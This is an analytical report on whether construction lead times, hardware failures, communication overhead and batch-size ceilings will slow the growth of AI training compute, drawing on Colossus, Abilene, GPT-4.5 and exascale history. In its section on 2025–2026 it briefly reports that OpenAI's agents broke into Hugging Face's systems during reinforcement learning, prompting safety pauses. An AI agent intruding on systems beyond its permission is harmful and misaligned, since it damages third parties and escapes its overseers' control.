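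The best-known case of fast building is Colossus, a cluster that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Musk said it took 122 days from start to finish (Fortune, 2024). Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia (2024), so about five-sixths of the 122 days passed before there were any chips to connect. Training could also begin before the cluster was complete, since Epoch AI records 25,000 chips running three weeks before the full 100,000.

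Five and a half months after the opening, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, which was the next public sign of a much larger job. R&D World says the expansion from 100,000 to 200,000 chips took 92 days. If xAI counted from the opening, the added chips were in place by early December 2024, over two months before xAI reported the larger jobs. xAI's report doesn't establish when those jobs began, or whether a single training run used all those chips.

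Published building times for Colossus 2 differ by a factor of more than two. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, gives 91 days in its share-sale prospectus. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* contrasts this with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, counted six months to the first 200 megawatts, compared with around 15 months for other builders' large clusters. By Epoch AI's dates, 233 days passed between the first land clearing and the first 110,000 chips. The three counts probably start from different events. SemiAnalysis also thought the site could reach a gigawatt three months after the first 200 megawatts, but by Epoch AI's dates it took eight months to get close to that.

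SpaceX stated in the same prospectus in May 2026 that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That was seven months after the first chips came online, but SpaceX didn't say when the run began.

### The Abilene site

The site in Abilene, Texas, is a better guide to ordinary construction at this scale, because the developer Crusoe built it from bare ground. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reports that the first GB200 racks arrived in June 2025, a year after construction began, and were used for early training and other work. Filling the first building with about 50,000 chips took roughly three more months. Crusoe announced at the end of September 2025 that the site was live, but according to Epoch AI, the second building was not running until late December.

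OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site. That many GPUs fill about two buildings, so a run using all of them is very unlikely to have started before the end of December 2025, three months after the announced opening and 19 months after the land clearing. OpenAI could have started earlier in one building and added the rest of the chips during the run. The model came out in September 2026, nearly a year after the site opened.

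The remaining buildings show that a lot of work can be left after a building looks finished. In satellite images from March 2026, the third and fourth buildings seemed complete. A month later, Oracle, which owns the chips, reported only 200 megawatts in operation, the capacity of the first two. Epoch AI then moved its estimated date for the next two buildings from the beginning of April to late May, and for the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* had given mid-2026 as the target for the whole campus, but by 10 September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings.

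A delay of four or five months is modest for a project of more than two years, and chip installation went faster than early plans called for. Data Center Dynamics described a plan for 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, the site had passed that total by May, even if each GB200 in the plan was a module with two GPUs.

There is still no reliable public figure for utilisation over a complete training run on 100,000 chips or more, and none of these dates shows how efficiently the chips worked once they were running. The 95% figure in Nvidia's announcement about Colossus is data throughput, the share of the network's capacity that carried data successfully. Chips can spend much of their time waiting even on a network that works this well. Whoever estimated Astra's training compute probably had to assume a utilisation, so that estimate doesn't help either. Meta's test on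 98,000 chips measured stalls and recovery, not utilisation.

### What OpenAI had to change for GPT-4.5

The fullest account of moving to a larger scale is a recorded conversation among members of the OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5, a model announced in February 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑4.5*). According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the conversation, the team said the project began about two years earlier, when they knew a large new cluster was coming. They prepared for about a year before training, partly through large trial runs that tested whether improvements found in small models still helped in bigger ones. For the last six to nine months, the people designing the model worked closely with those designing the computing system.

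OpenAI could not reuse its GPT-4 software unchanged to train GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said the team had to change how it managed the state of the run and had to spread training over several clusters, because no single cluster had enough capacity. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes him as saying that even the new system was at "the edge of what we could keep up with". For another tenfold increase, he wanted fault tolerance designed together with the model, so that engineers would not have to keep such a large run going by hand.

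The team began training with known problems still unsolved, because waiting for a perfect system would have taken too long. Hardware failures were frequent at first. The developers blamed the new generation of chips, whose faults nobody yet understood well, and said that the failure rate fell significantly later in the run. A company that assumes the later failure rate from the start will therefore overestimate how much training it will complete in the first months.

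One software bug crashed the run once every hundred to thousand steps. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct answer, an error in the summation function of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. OpenAI's model used a part of the code that most users never reach. Fixing the error also fixed several other faults that had seemed unrelated.

Early in the run, the status display showed that training would take two years. That estimate fell as engineers fixed problems. If the project began in spring 2023 and the team prepared for a year, training started around spring 2024, at most about ten months before the release. The run must then have averaged more than twice the speed implied by the first estimate. This is a rough inference from recollections, but a cluster that starts at less than half its eventual speed gets much less training done in its first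 weeks than it would at full speed.

OpenAI did its year of preparation while others were building the cluster, so that work adds to the lead time only if the software is ready later than the chips. The slow start can't overlap with construction in the same way, since some faults appear only when the whole system is running. According to Deciphr AI's notes, the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, but the experience made it much easier to train a model of GPT-4's size again. The first run at a new scale is therefore probably a poor guide to later runs at that scale.

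### Epoch AI's argument about lead times

Epoch AI argues that larger expansions will take longer and that this will slow investment. It expects few investors to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the cost would be so high and the profits are uncertain. They would rather fund a smaller expansion, let the company sell the resulting product, and then decide about the next one. If each expansion takes longer to build, investors have to wait longer to see whether it paid off.

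Epoch AI defines lead time as the period from planning a new AI model to releasing it. It estimates lead time from what the developer would have to buy or build at each level of investment.

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
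| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expanding a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimates are based on particular cases. Meta waited six months for an expansion of 10,000 A100s. Chip factories wait 12 to 18 months for equipment from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, and then have to install it and reduce the number of defective chips. TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, expected construction in Arizona to take about three years, and permits can add more time.

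The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold steps. This gives Epoch AI's figure of about one year per step. The evidence for this figure is weakest at the sizes that matter for the projection, because the only entry above $30 billion is a new chip factory. TSMC builds factories for all its customers and could start one before any particular AI company ordered chips. However, Epoch AI points out that several AI companies may have to share the factory's output.

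The table lists almost no engineering obstacles, and it has no separate entry for the time needed to get a large run stable. At Colossus and Abilene, training began within weeks of the first racks. OpenAI's account suggests that a new cluster may then run far below its eventual speed for some time, but that period is short compared with the years in the lower half of the table.

### Why the projected delay is five years

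Epoch AI takes OpenAI as its example. In mid-2025 the company probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. That rate comes from just two figures, $6 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025, and both are for spending on compute, not for the stock. At 2.2 times a year, the number of years needed to reach a trillion dollars is

n = ln(1,000/15)/ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3

or late 2030. The increase amounts to log₁₀(1,000/15) ≈ 1.8 tenfold steps. If every step makes the last project arrive a year later, the delay is 1.8 years and the company gets there in 2032.

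The later date of 2035 requires delays that accumulate, as Epoch AI specifies. One way to calculate this is to suppose that the company expands 2.2-fold in each round and that each round originally took a year. Every round has to wait for the one before. Each round also becomes longer by k years for every tenfold increase since the start. With s = log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34 tenfold steps per round, and treating growth as continuous, the total time is

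n + k × s × n²/2

With k = 1, the formula gives 5.3 + 4.9 = 10.2 years, which ends in 2035. Epoch AI describes its adjustment only in words, so its own calculation may differ. Epoch AI also writes at one point as if its estimate were 8 months per tenfold step, and suggests that the true figure might be only 4. These choices affect the result.

| Extra lead time per tenfold step | Projects overlap | Each project waits for the last |
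|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2030 |
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2032 | 2034 |
| 12 months | 2032 | 2035 |

Whether projects overlap matters more than whether the extra time is 8 or 12 months, and so far companies have overlapped them. xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 the same month the first Colossus reached 200,000 chips. Builders at Abilene were working on later buildings before anyone could know what Astra would earn. Epoch AI's data on Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana begins in December 2024, when the largest existing cluster was a small fraction of Hyperion's planned size.

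In the same data, Hyperion reaches the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about three years after the record begins. Epoch AI had expected the site in late 2029 or 2030 in its article on lead times. Still, Cottier finds that no site will have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which he expects the capacity of the largest site to return to its earlier trend. Overlapping projects can keep up average growth and still leave gaps of a year or more between record-setting sites.

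Investors might be less willing to overlap projects that cost $300 billion each than projects that cost $30 billion each. A disappointing product could then delay the next expansion, as Epoch AI's argument requires. But the delay would result from a financial decision, and the long construction time would only make a wrong decision more expensive.

The projection also concerns a company's whole stock of compute rather than the compute used in one training run. Epoch AI expects that training runs could take a larger share of that stock and so keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after the stock's growth slows.

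### Can companies shorten the wait?

Building in phases already lets companies start using a site before it is complete. At Abilene, OpenAI could use the first building 13 months before the estimated completion of the last. Phasing helps most when a developer can add chips during a training run or when the first phase is large enough by itself, and less when a run needs the whole site from the beginning. Epoch AI adds that builders sometimes use the first building to find mistakes before they finish the others, which limits how much work they can do in parallel.

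Companies can also apply for permits before they have raised the money to build, which removes some waiting at little cost. Or they can spend more to build faster. xAI used an existing building and, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes, installed standard racks in a layout it could repeat quickly. It avoided much of the wait for a grid connection by supplying its own power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1.3 gigawatts of generation, mainly from the company's own gas turbines and batteries. Running the turbines carries legal risks. The Decoder reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law, and that SpaceX warns investors about injunctions and revoked permits.

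Robots might eventually speed up construction, and AI systems might design better projects, though Epoch AI calls these possibilities very speculative. Investors might also learn to predict a model's commercial value from tests instead of waiting for its sales. A government could fund a large programme for strategic reasons, without any commercial evidence. Epoch AI considers these objections and still expects lead times to lengthen enough to slow growth.

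xAI's record gives that view some support, even though the company builds faster than the table allows. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first Colossus reached $5.3 billion of capital cost in 131 days, and Colossus 2 reached $35.8 billion in 472 days. The second site took 11 months longer for 6.8 times the investment, or a little over 13 months per tenfold step. Two sites are far too few to establish a rule, and one of them reused an old factory. But they suggest that a company can cut months or years from every project and still find that larger ones take longer.

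## Has an engineering limit already slowed growth?

No public evidence shows that an engineering limit has slowed the growth of training compute, although researchers have warned more than once that the largest computers would soon stop working well as single machines. Measured growth is slower than OpenAI reported in 2018, but much of the difference comes from better data, and cost alone would have ended the faster trend. A second possible slowdown began in 2025, when GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A change in training methods explains this better than engineering problems do, although those problems may have encouraged the change.

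### The 2022 forecast of traffic jams

In early 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted in *AI and Compute* that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, a rate of more than elevenfold a year. They named three limits: the cost of training, the supply of AI chips, and "traffic jams across many processors".

They calculated when the trend would reach the limits on cost and chips. At the cloud prices of the time, a training run that kept to the trend would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the US economy produces in a year. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips would run out at about the same time, with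 one run needing every AI chip in every data centre for three years by December 2025.

Lohn and Musser made no such calculation for their argument about traffic jams. They reasoned only that communication would take up a significant part of the time as engineers split models across more chips. Their example was Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model that Nvidia and Microsoft trained on 4,480 GPUs. Each copy of the model took up 280 GPUs, with its layers spread over 35 servers and every layer cut into eight slices. They called managing this traffic "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and expected new technical problems above roughly a trillion parameters.

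They estimated that money and chips would have allowed far larger models than that. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, about 0.2% of the chips they thought data centres received annually, and would cost just over $2 billion. So if anything stopped developers between one trillion and 100 trillion parameters, it would have to be the traffic.

Developers have since reached part of that range. Meta's largest job had two trillion parameters, and its test on 98,000 GPUs used 22 times as many chips as Megatron-Turing. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Communication still reduces utilisation somewhat in these runs, but it didn't stop them. Nobody has publicly trained a model with 100 trillion parameters, so the upper end of the range remains untested.

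The broader forecast that the trend would break was correct. Lohn and Musser estimated that the trend would reach just over a million petaFLOPS-days (about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP) by the end of 2021. Had it continued at the same rate, it would have reached 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP by September 2026, about 8,000 times Astra's estimated training compute.

However, part of the break comes from a correction to the data. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used more models than OpenAI had and put growth at only about fourfold a year, nearly the same as today's rate. The same study treated the very large models that companies had trained since 2015 or 2016 as a separate group, whose compute grew only 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Growth has since fallen sharply, stayed about the same or risen, depending on which of these rates one starts from. Epoch AI's larger dataset does show a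 slowdown among the largest models, but it happened around 2018, more than three years before the CSET report.

Even a real break in the trend would not be evidence of network congestion, because any one of the three limits could have ended elevenfold growth. For example, a training run that costs more than US GDP is impossible however well its network works.

Lohn and Musser also suspected that the slowdown had already begun, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted and no much larger model had followed. Another possible reason they gave for the wait was that OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as its programming tool Codex. GPT-4 came out 14 months after their paper and used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Compute had therefore grown about 4.6-fold a year on average since GPT-3, so the pause was not a sign of a limit.

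### Exascale: forecasts and results

Supercomputing has a longer record of such forecasts. An exascale computer does at least 10¹⁸ operations a second on 64-bit numbers, a thousand times as many as the first petascale machines of 2008. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*, scientists at first questioned whether anyone could build one. In 2008, a working group for the US defence research agency DARPA listed four main obstacles in order of difficulty. Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first official exascale machine in 2022. *Frontier* (2023), a technical description of the system, compares the machine with the working group's report.

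| Obstacle, hardest first | Working group, 2008 | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Power per 10¹⁸ operations a second | Target 20 megawatts; designs needed 68 to 155 | 19 megawatts |
| Memory and storage | In many cases 1,000 times that of petascale machines | Far less, because of cost |
| Operations in parallel | About a billion cores | About 530 million threads, two operations each per cycle |
| Time between hardware failures | 24 minutes, or 4 hours with parts ten times as reliable | Not much more than 4 hours |

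(The paper gives the number of threads as 500,000, but its own figures multiply to 530 million.)

The group ranked power as the first obstacle, and chip designers solved it. Failures, which the group ranked last, are still a problem for Frontier, mainly because of memory errors and faulty power supplies. Frontier fails less often than once every 24 minutes partly because its processors are larger, so it needs fewer of them. It also has less memory and storage than the group wanted, so fewer parts can break.

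Cappello, Geist and colleagues were also still worried in 2014. In *Toward Exascale Resilience*, they reasoned that because processor clock speeds had stopped rising, a machine 1,000 times as powerful would need at least 1,000 times as many parts and fail at least 1,000 times as often. They cited a prediction that large jobs might fail every 30 minutes, and feared that such machines would "never stay up long enough to progress in their computations". In 2009, saving a checkpoint had often taken 15 to 30 minutes. With failures every half hour, a machine that took that long to save would have spent all its time saving and restarting.

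Engineers had already begun to solve this problem. They saved most checkpoints in a server's own memory or on its local drive, kept further copies on other servers, and used the slow shared disks only to protect against a failure of the whole system. Argonne National Laboratory's summary of the paper describes how checkpointing went from being considered a dead end to being the favourite approach in five years. The assumption about the number of parts was also wrong. Frontier has about 37,600 GPUs, each doing thousands of operations at once.

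Getting Frontier to work was still difficult. Frontier's programme director, Justin Whitt, says in insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022) that the time between failures on such a system "is hours, it's not days". Data Center Dynamics' *Frontier supercomputer suffering daily hardware failures during testing* mentions GPU problems and earlier network trouble that lasted from late 2021 into spring 2022. But five scientific programs that had to run 50 times as fast as on older machines ran 70 to 500 times as fast.

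Frontier's designers also removed a communication bottleneck by connecting each GPU directly to the network. A simulation program that ran at only 48% efficiency on 4,600 servers of Summit, Oak Ridge's previous machine, reached 96% on 9,200 servers of Frontier. The programmers attribute the improvement to the direct connections.

### What carries over to AI clusters

Pessimistic forecasters of exascale computing were right that a machine with enough parts would fail often, but they underestimated how far engineers could change the way it recovers. AI clusters of 100,000 chips now fail at least as often as the forecasters expected exascale machines to fail. However, Meta's redesigned recovery method saves much of the time that ordinary restarts would lose.

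Faster chips help AI developers too, but only partly. The number of chips in the largest training runs has grown much more slowly than training compute, but it is still growing, so the time between failures keeps shrinking.

Frontier's speed records are less informative about AI training because the jobs were short. The longer part of one reactor simulation took 43 minutes, and a simulation of tungsten atoms on 7,000 servers ran for an hour. Jobs that short will often finish between two failures, but a 90-day training run on a machine that fails every four hours would have to survive about 540 failures.

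The 96% efficiency doesn't transfer to AI training either. That program simulated a larger problem on the larger machine, so every GPU kept plenty of work. In training, the batch size can't grow as fast as the number of chips, so each chip has less work to do per step.

### Why supercomputer growth slowed

Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a standard set of equations. Erich Strohmaier, who co-authors the list, is quoted in Data Center Knowledge as putting performance growth at about 80% a year until 2013 and about 40% since. After five years at the lower rate, performance is less than a third of what it would have been at the higher one.

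Growth slowed first among the smaller machines. The speed of the 500th-fastest system grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year afterwards, according to eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends*. The combined speed of all 500 systems did not fall below its old trend until 2013, and the change is harder to see in the top machine (The Next Platform, 2019). In *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020) found that every number-one system from 1997 to 2018 was ahead of Moore's law, which they defined as a doubling every 18 months. If the difficulty of making many processors work together had caused the slowdown, the largest systems should have slowed first.

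Strohmaier attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, smaller transistors had also used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. That stopped in the early 2000s, several years before growth on the list slowed. The change in 2008 coincided with a recession but outlasted it. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* adds that some buyers held back their budgets while they waited for exascale machines. TOP500 found no definitive cause.

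Supercomputers are also hard to compare with AI because their budgets are much smaller. The US government planned to spend $400–600 million on a machine like Frontier, a small fraction of what xAI's second Colossus site cost. Experts can't agree on why supercomputer growth slowed, despite decades of published speed measurements. The cause of a slowdown in AI training would be even harder to find, because companies publish almost no measurements.

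### Did growth slow in 2025 and 2026?

The largest known training runs stayed close to the trend until mid-2025. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record grew nearly fourfold a year. Over the next 14 months it only doubled, to Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP, while continuing the trend would have meant a five- to sixfold increase. However, these figures are outside estimates. If those for Grok 4 and Astra are each wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the true change could be anywhere from a halving to an eightfold increase.

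Training compute grew slowly among the best models, which aren't always the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first main GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

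At least five explanations are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering trouble | Abandoned runs; utilisation or effective training time that falls as runs grow | A few developers' accounts, but no full record of a run on 100,000 chips |
| Shift to reinforcement learning | Smaller pre-training runs, then larger runs once the new methods mature | Outside estimates of total compute; rarely the split between stages |
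| Chips needed to serve users | A shrinking share of chips for research | Press reports on OpenAI's spending |
| Secrecy | Later disclosure of large runs | Little, until a company discloses them |
| Safety pauses | Their dates, and the runs they delayed | Most dates, but not the size of the runs |

The shift to reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for 2025. Until recently, language models typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, new methods made extra post-training much more valuable. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

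OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the spare chips for experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI believes GPT-4.5's weakness at programming seriously disappointed OpenAI, and told Transformer that it did worse than a smaller Anthropic model.

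The shift to post-training can't explain slow growth indefinitely. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it reaches the same level after eight months, and any further increase then adds noticeably to the total. Epoch AI therefore correctly expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. The shift explains GPT-5 well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the training compute record only doubled by September 2026.

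Demand from users is a weaker explanation, at least for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. Its estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the $500 million for Grok 4, so the final run took less than a tenth of one year's research spending. OpenAI could have paid for a larger run, though it would have had fewer chips left for experiments. There is no similar breakdown for 2026.

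Secrecy can make growth look slower than it is. The most recent part of any trend has the least complete data, and later estimates can change it, as they changed the 3.4-month doubling time. A single disclosed run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would put the record back on trend.

The safety pauses are better documented, but they came too late to explain much. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning that summer, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and says the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. These pauses came about a year after GPT-5's release and only weeks before Astra's. At fourfold to fivefold growth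 a year, a two-week delay puts a developer about 6% behind the trend.

A longer pause could matter more for models released in 2027. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A three-month pause would make a developer's training run about a third smaller than the trend predicts for that date. Anyone who later looks for an engineering limit in the data will need to account for which runs stopped and for how long.

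The evidence for engineering trouble comes mainly from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had great trouble training but did finish. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much a tenfold increase in pre-training compute should improve test scores. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, scored at least as well as this estimate predicted. If hardware errors had seriously damaged the model, it should have scored lower. However, test scores don't show how much the problems delayed the run or added to its cost.

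Engineering problems could also have slowed growth indirectly. If a large pre-training run takes hundreds of people and months of repairs, reinforcement learning on a smaller model becomes more attractive, and outsiders see only a change of method. They can't tell whether engineering problems contributed to that change, because OpenAI has not made public which larger runs it considered in 2024 and 2025, how much delay its engineers expected, or why it turned those runs down.

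## How much would each kind of obstacle change the projections?

A one-off loss of efficiency sets the growth of training compute back by months, while a delay that recurs with every larger cluster sets it back by years. A ceiling could stop growth as early as 2028 or not matter before the mid-2030s, depending mostly on how large a batch developers can use. The effect on capability forecasts also depends on whether better algorithms need more compute.

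### The baseline

The scenarios below are illustrative arithmetic, not published forecasts. They start from Grok 4, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and assume that the largest run grows fourfold a year. By mid-2030 this gives

5 × 10²⁶ × 4⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

With fivefold growth the figure is 1.6 × 10³⁰, three times as much, and runs reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in autumn 2029.

The record has already fallen behind this baseline, which stands at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra is estimated at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a level the baseline reached eight months earlier. Starting from Astra instead would make the dates below eight months later but leave the gaps between the scenarios much the same.

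### A loss of efficiency

Suppose an obstacle leaves a fraction f of the compute a run would otherwise have delivered, while everything else keeps growing by a factor G each year. The time needed to make up the loss is

ln(1/f)/ln G years

The largest loss in Meta's data comes from restarts. Salpekar and colleagues reported about 96% effective training time on 32,000 chips and calculated that it would be 44% on 100,000 chips with ordinary restarts. That drop would reduce effective compute to 46% of what it would otherwise be. Developers would need about seven months to make up the loss if compute grows fourfold a year, or six months if it grows fivefold. Meta expects 80% effective training time with its redesigned recovery method, which would reduce the delay to less than two months.

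Developers lose these seven months only once if effective training time stays at 44%. Keeping it there takes continual work because larger clusters fail more often. If the number of chips grows 1.7-fold a year, engineers have to cut the product of the failure rate per chip and the time lost to each failure by about 40% a year to stay at 44%. Salpekar and colleagues doubt that ordinary restart times can even remain stable as clusters grow.

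Losses from communication between chips can also grow as clusters get larger. Suppose useful output rises only as the number of chips to the power 0.9. Ten times as many chips then do 7.9 times the work, which is 21% less than if output rose in proportion to the number of chips. That loss equals two months of growth in training compute. At the recent growth rate of 1.7-fold a year, developers take more than four years to increase the number of chips tenfold, so the loss lowers the yearly growth of training compute only from 4-fold to 3.8-fold.

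An exponent of 0.9 may be too optimistic. In Gopalan and Ali's measurements, training ran eight times as fast on sixteen times as many servers, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.75. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in chips loses 44% of the speedup that perfect scaling would give, equivalent to five months of growth. The loss also matters more once runs stop getting longer, because developers will then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

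### A delay that repeats

In the baseline, each fourfold step takes 12 months. If each step takes 18 months instead, yearly growth falls to

4^(12/18) ≈ 2.5

The largest training run in mid-2030 then uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the baseline. Runs reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the start of 2033, two and a half years later than in the baseline. If baseline growth is fivefold, lengthening each step in the same way makes the 2030 run about 15 times smaller.

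A six-month delay does far less harm if it happens only once. A single late data centre halves the largest run at any given date, but the gap stops growing if the next cluster arrives on its original schedule. Companies can keep to that schedule by starting the next site before the current one is finished, as xAI did in Memphis. The 18-month case assumes that companies don't do this, or that something else slows every step by the same amount.

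Each expansion could also take longer than the one before, as in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, where a trillion-dollar cluster is delayed from about 2030 to about 2035. Growth in a company's stock of chips would then keep slowing instead of settling at a lower rate.

### A ceiling

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation gives two possible ceilings for a three-month training run, 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The baseline projection reaches the lower ceiling in early 2028 and the upper one in early 2033. If compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches them in autumn 2027 and early 2032.

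Only the upper figure is a hard limit. Above the lower one, ten times as many chips still provide 4.6 times the compute in the simplest case. If developers kept increasing the number of chips fourfold a year and nothing else improved, training compute would grow 2.5-fold a year from early 2028, the same rate as in the 18-month case. Compute would reach the baseline's mid-2030 figure 14 months late. This estimate is pessimistic because the simplest case assumes a fixed model size, and larger models would make fuller use of the chips.

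Training compute grows so fast that raising a ceiling tenfold delays the date when runs reach it by only 20 months. Still, the uncertainty about batch size is large enough to move these dates by years. When Epoch AI used the batch-size law of Zhang and colleagues, the lower threshold rose to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which the baseline doesn't reach until late 2031. With the batch size DeepSeek used for V3, the upper ceiling rises to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, and the date moves from early 2033 to late 2034.

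A limit on the number of chips would slow growth less than a limit on FLOP. If chips fail as often as those that trained Llama 3, a cluster with ordinary restarts does the most useful work at about 300,000 chips. Training compute could still about double each year after that, because chips get about 1.4 times faster each year and runs get about 1.4 times longer. Once runs reach their economic limit of about nine months, only faster chips add growth, and a tenfold increase takes nearly seven years.

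| Scenario | Mid-2030, 4× a year | Mid-2030, 5× a year | Reaches 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP (4× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | Mid-2030 |
| Effective training time falls from 96% to 44% | 2.3 × 10²⁹ | 7.2 × 10²⁹ | Early 2031 |
| Output grows as chips to the power 0.9 | 3.9 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | Autumn 2030 |
| Each step takes 18 months | 5.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | Start of 2033 |
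| Hard ceiling at 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ | Never |
| Hard ceiling at 2 × 10³¹ | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | Mid-2030 |

### Why a repeated delay matters more than a loss

On a logarithmic scale, the baseline is a straight line:

log C = log C₀ + t × log G

C₀ is the compute of the first run, t is the number of years since then, and G is the yearly growth factor. A constant loss multiplies every run by the same fraction f, which adds log f to the right-hand side. Since f is less than 1, the line moves down but stays parallel to the baseline. If each step takes s times as long, the last term becomes (t/s) × log G, so the line is less steep and the gap to the baseline widens every year. The table shows training compute in three of the scenarios as a share of the baseline.

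| | One-off loss (44% effective training time) | 18-month steps | Hard ceiling at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 46% | 63% | 100% |
| Mid-2028 | 46% | 25% | 63% |
| Mid-2030 | 46% | 10% | 4% |
| Mid-2032 | 46% | 4% | 0.2% |

In the first year, the one-off loss looks worse than the repeated delay, and the ceiling has no visible effect. A forecaster with only one or two new data points can't tell which case applies. For example, Astra's estimated compute is 40% of the baseline after 14 months, which either a one-off loss or slower growth could explain. By mid-2028, the one-off loss and the 18-month steps would differ by almost a factor of two, which is about the smallest difference that outside estimates of training compute could detect.

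The obstacles also make one another worse. If growth has already slowed to 2.5-fold a year, developers need ten months instead of seven to make up for the fall in effective training time.

### A forecast with a slowdown built in

In 2022, Epoch AI published a projection that assumed growth in training compute would slow at an uncertain date. Training compute had doubled roughly every 20 months for decades, in line with Moore's law, and then every six months from about 2010. Epoch AI reasoned that the faster growth had to end eventually, because spending on training cannot grow much faster than the economy for many years. It used the term "reversion date" for the time when growth would again look more like the old trend.

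The projected end of the fast trend depended on how quickly computing became cheaper. Epoch AI gave a weight of 75% to a pessimistic scenario in which the cost of computing takes 12 years to fall tenfold and the fast trend lasts about eight more years, until 2030. It gave 20% to a middle scenario in which the trend lasts 12 years, and 5% to an optimistic one in which it lasts 18. Chips designed specially for AI contribute three years in the middle scenario and six in the optimistic one.

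Growth did not switch abruptly from one trend to the other. For a reversion date R, the growth rate in year t was

g = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w), with w = e^(−(t−2022)²/(2(R−2022)²))

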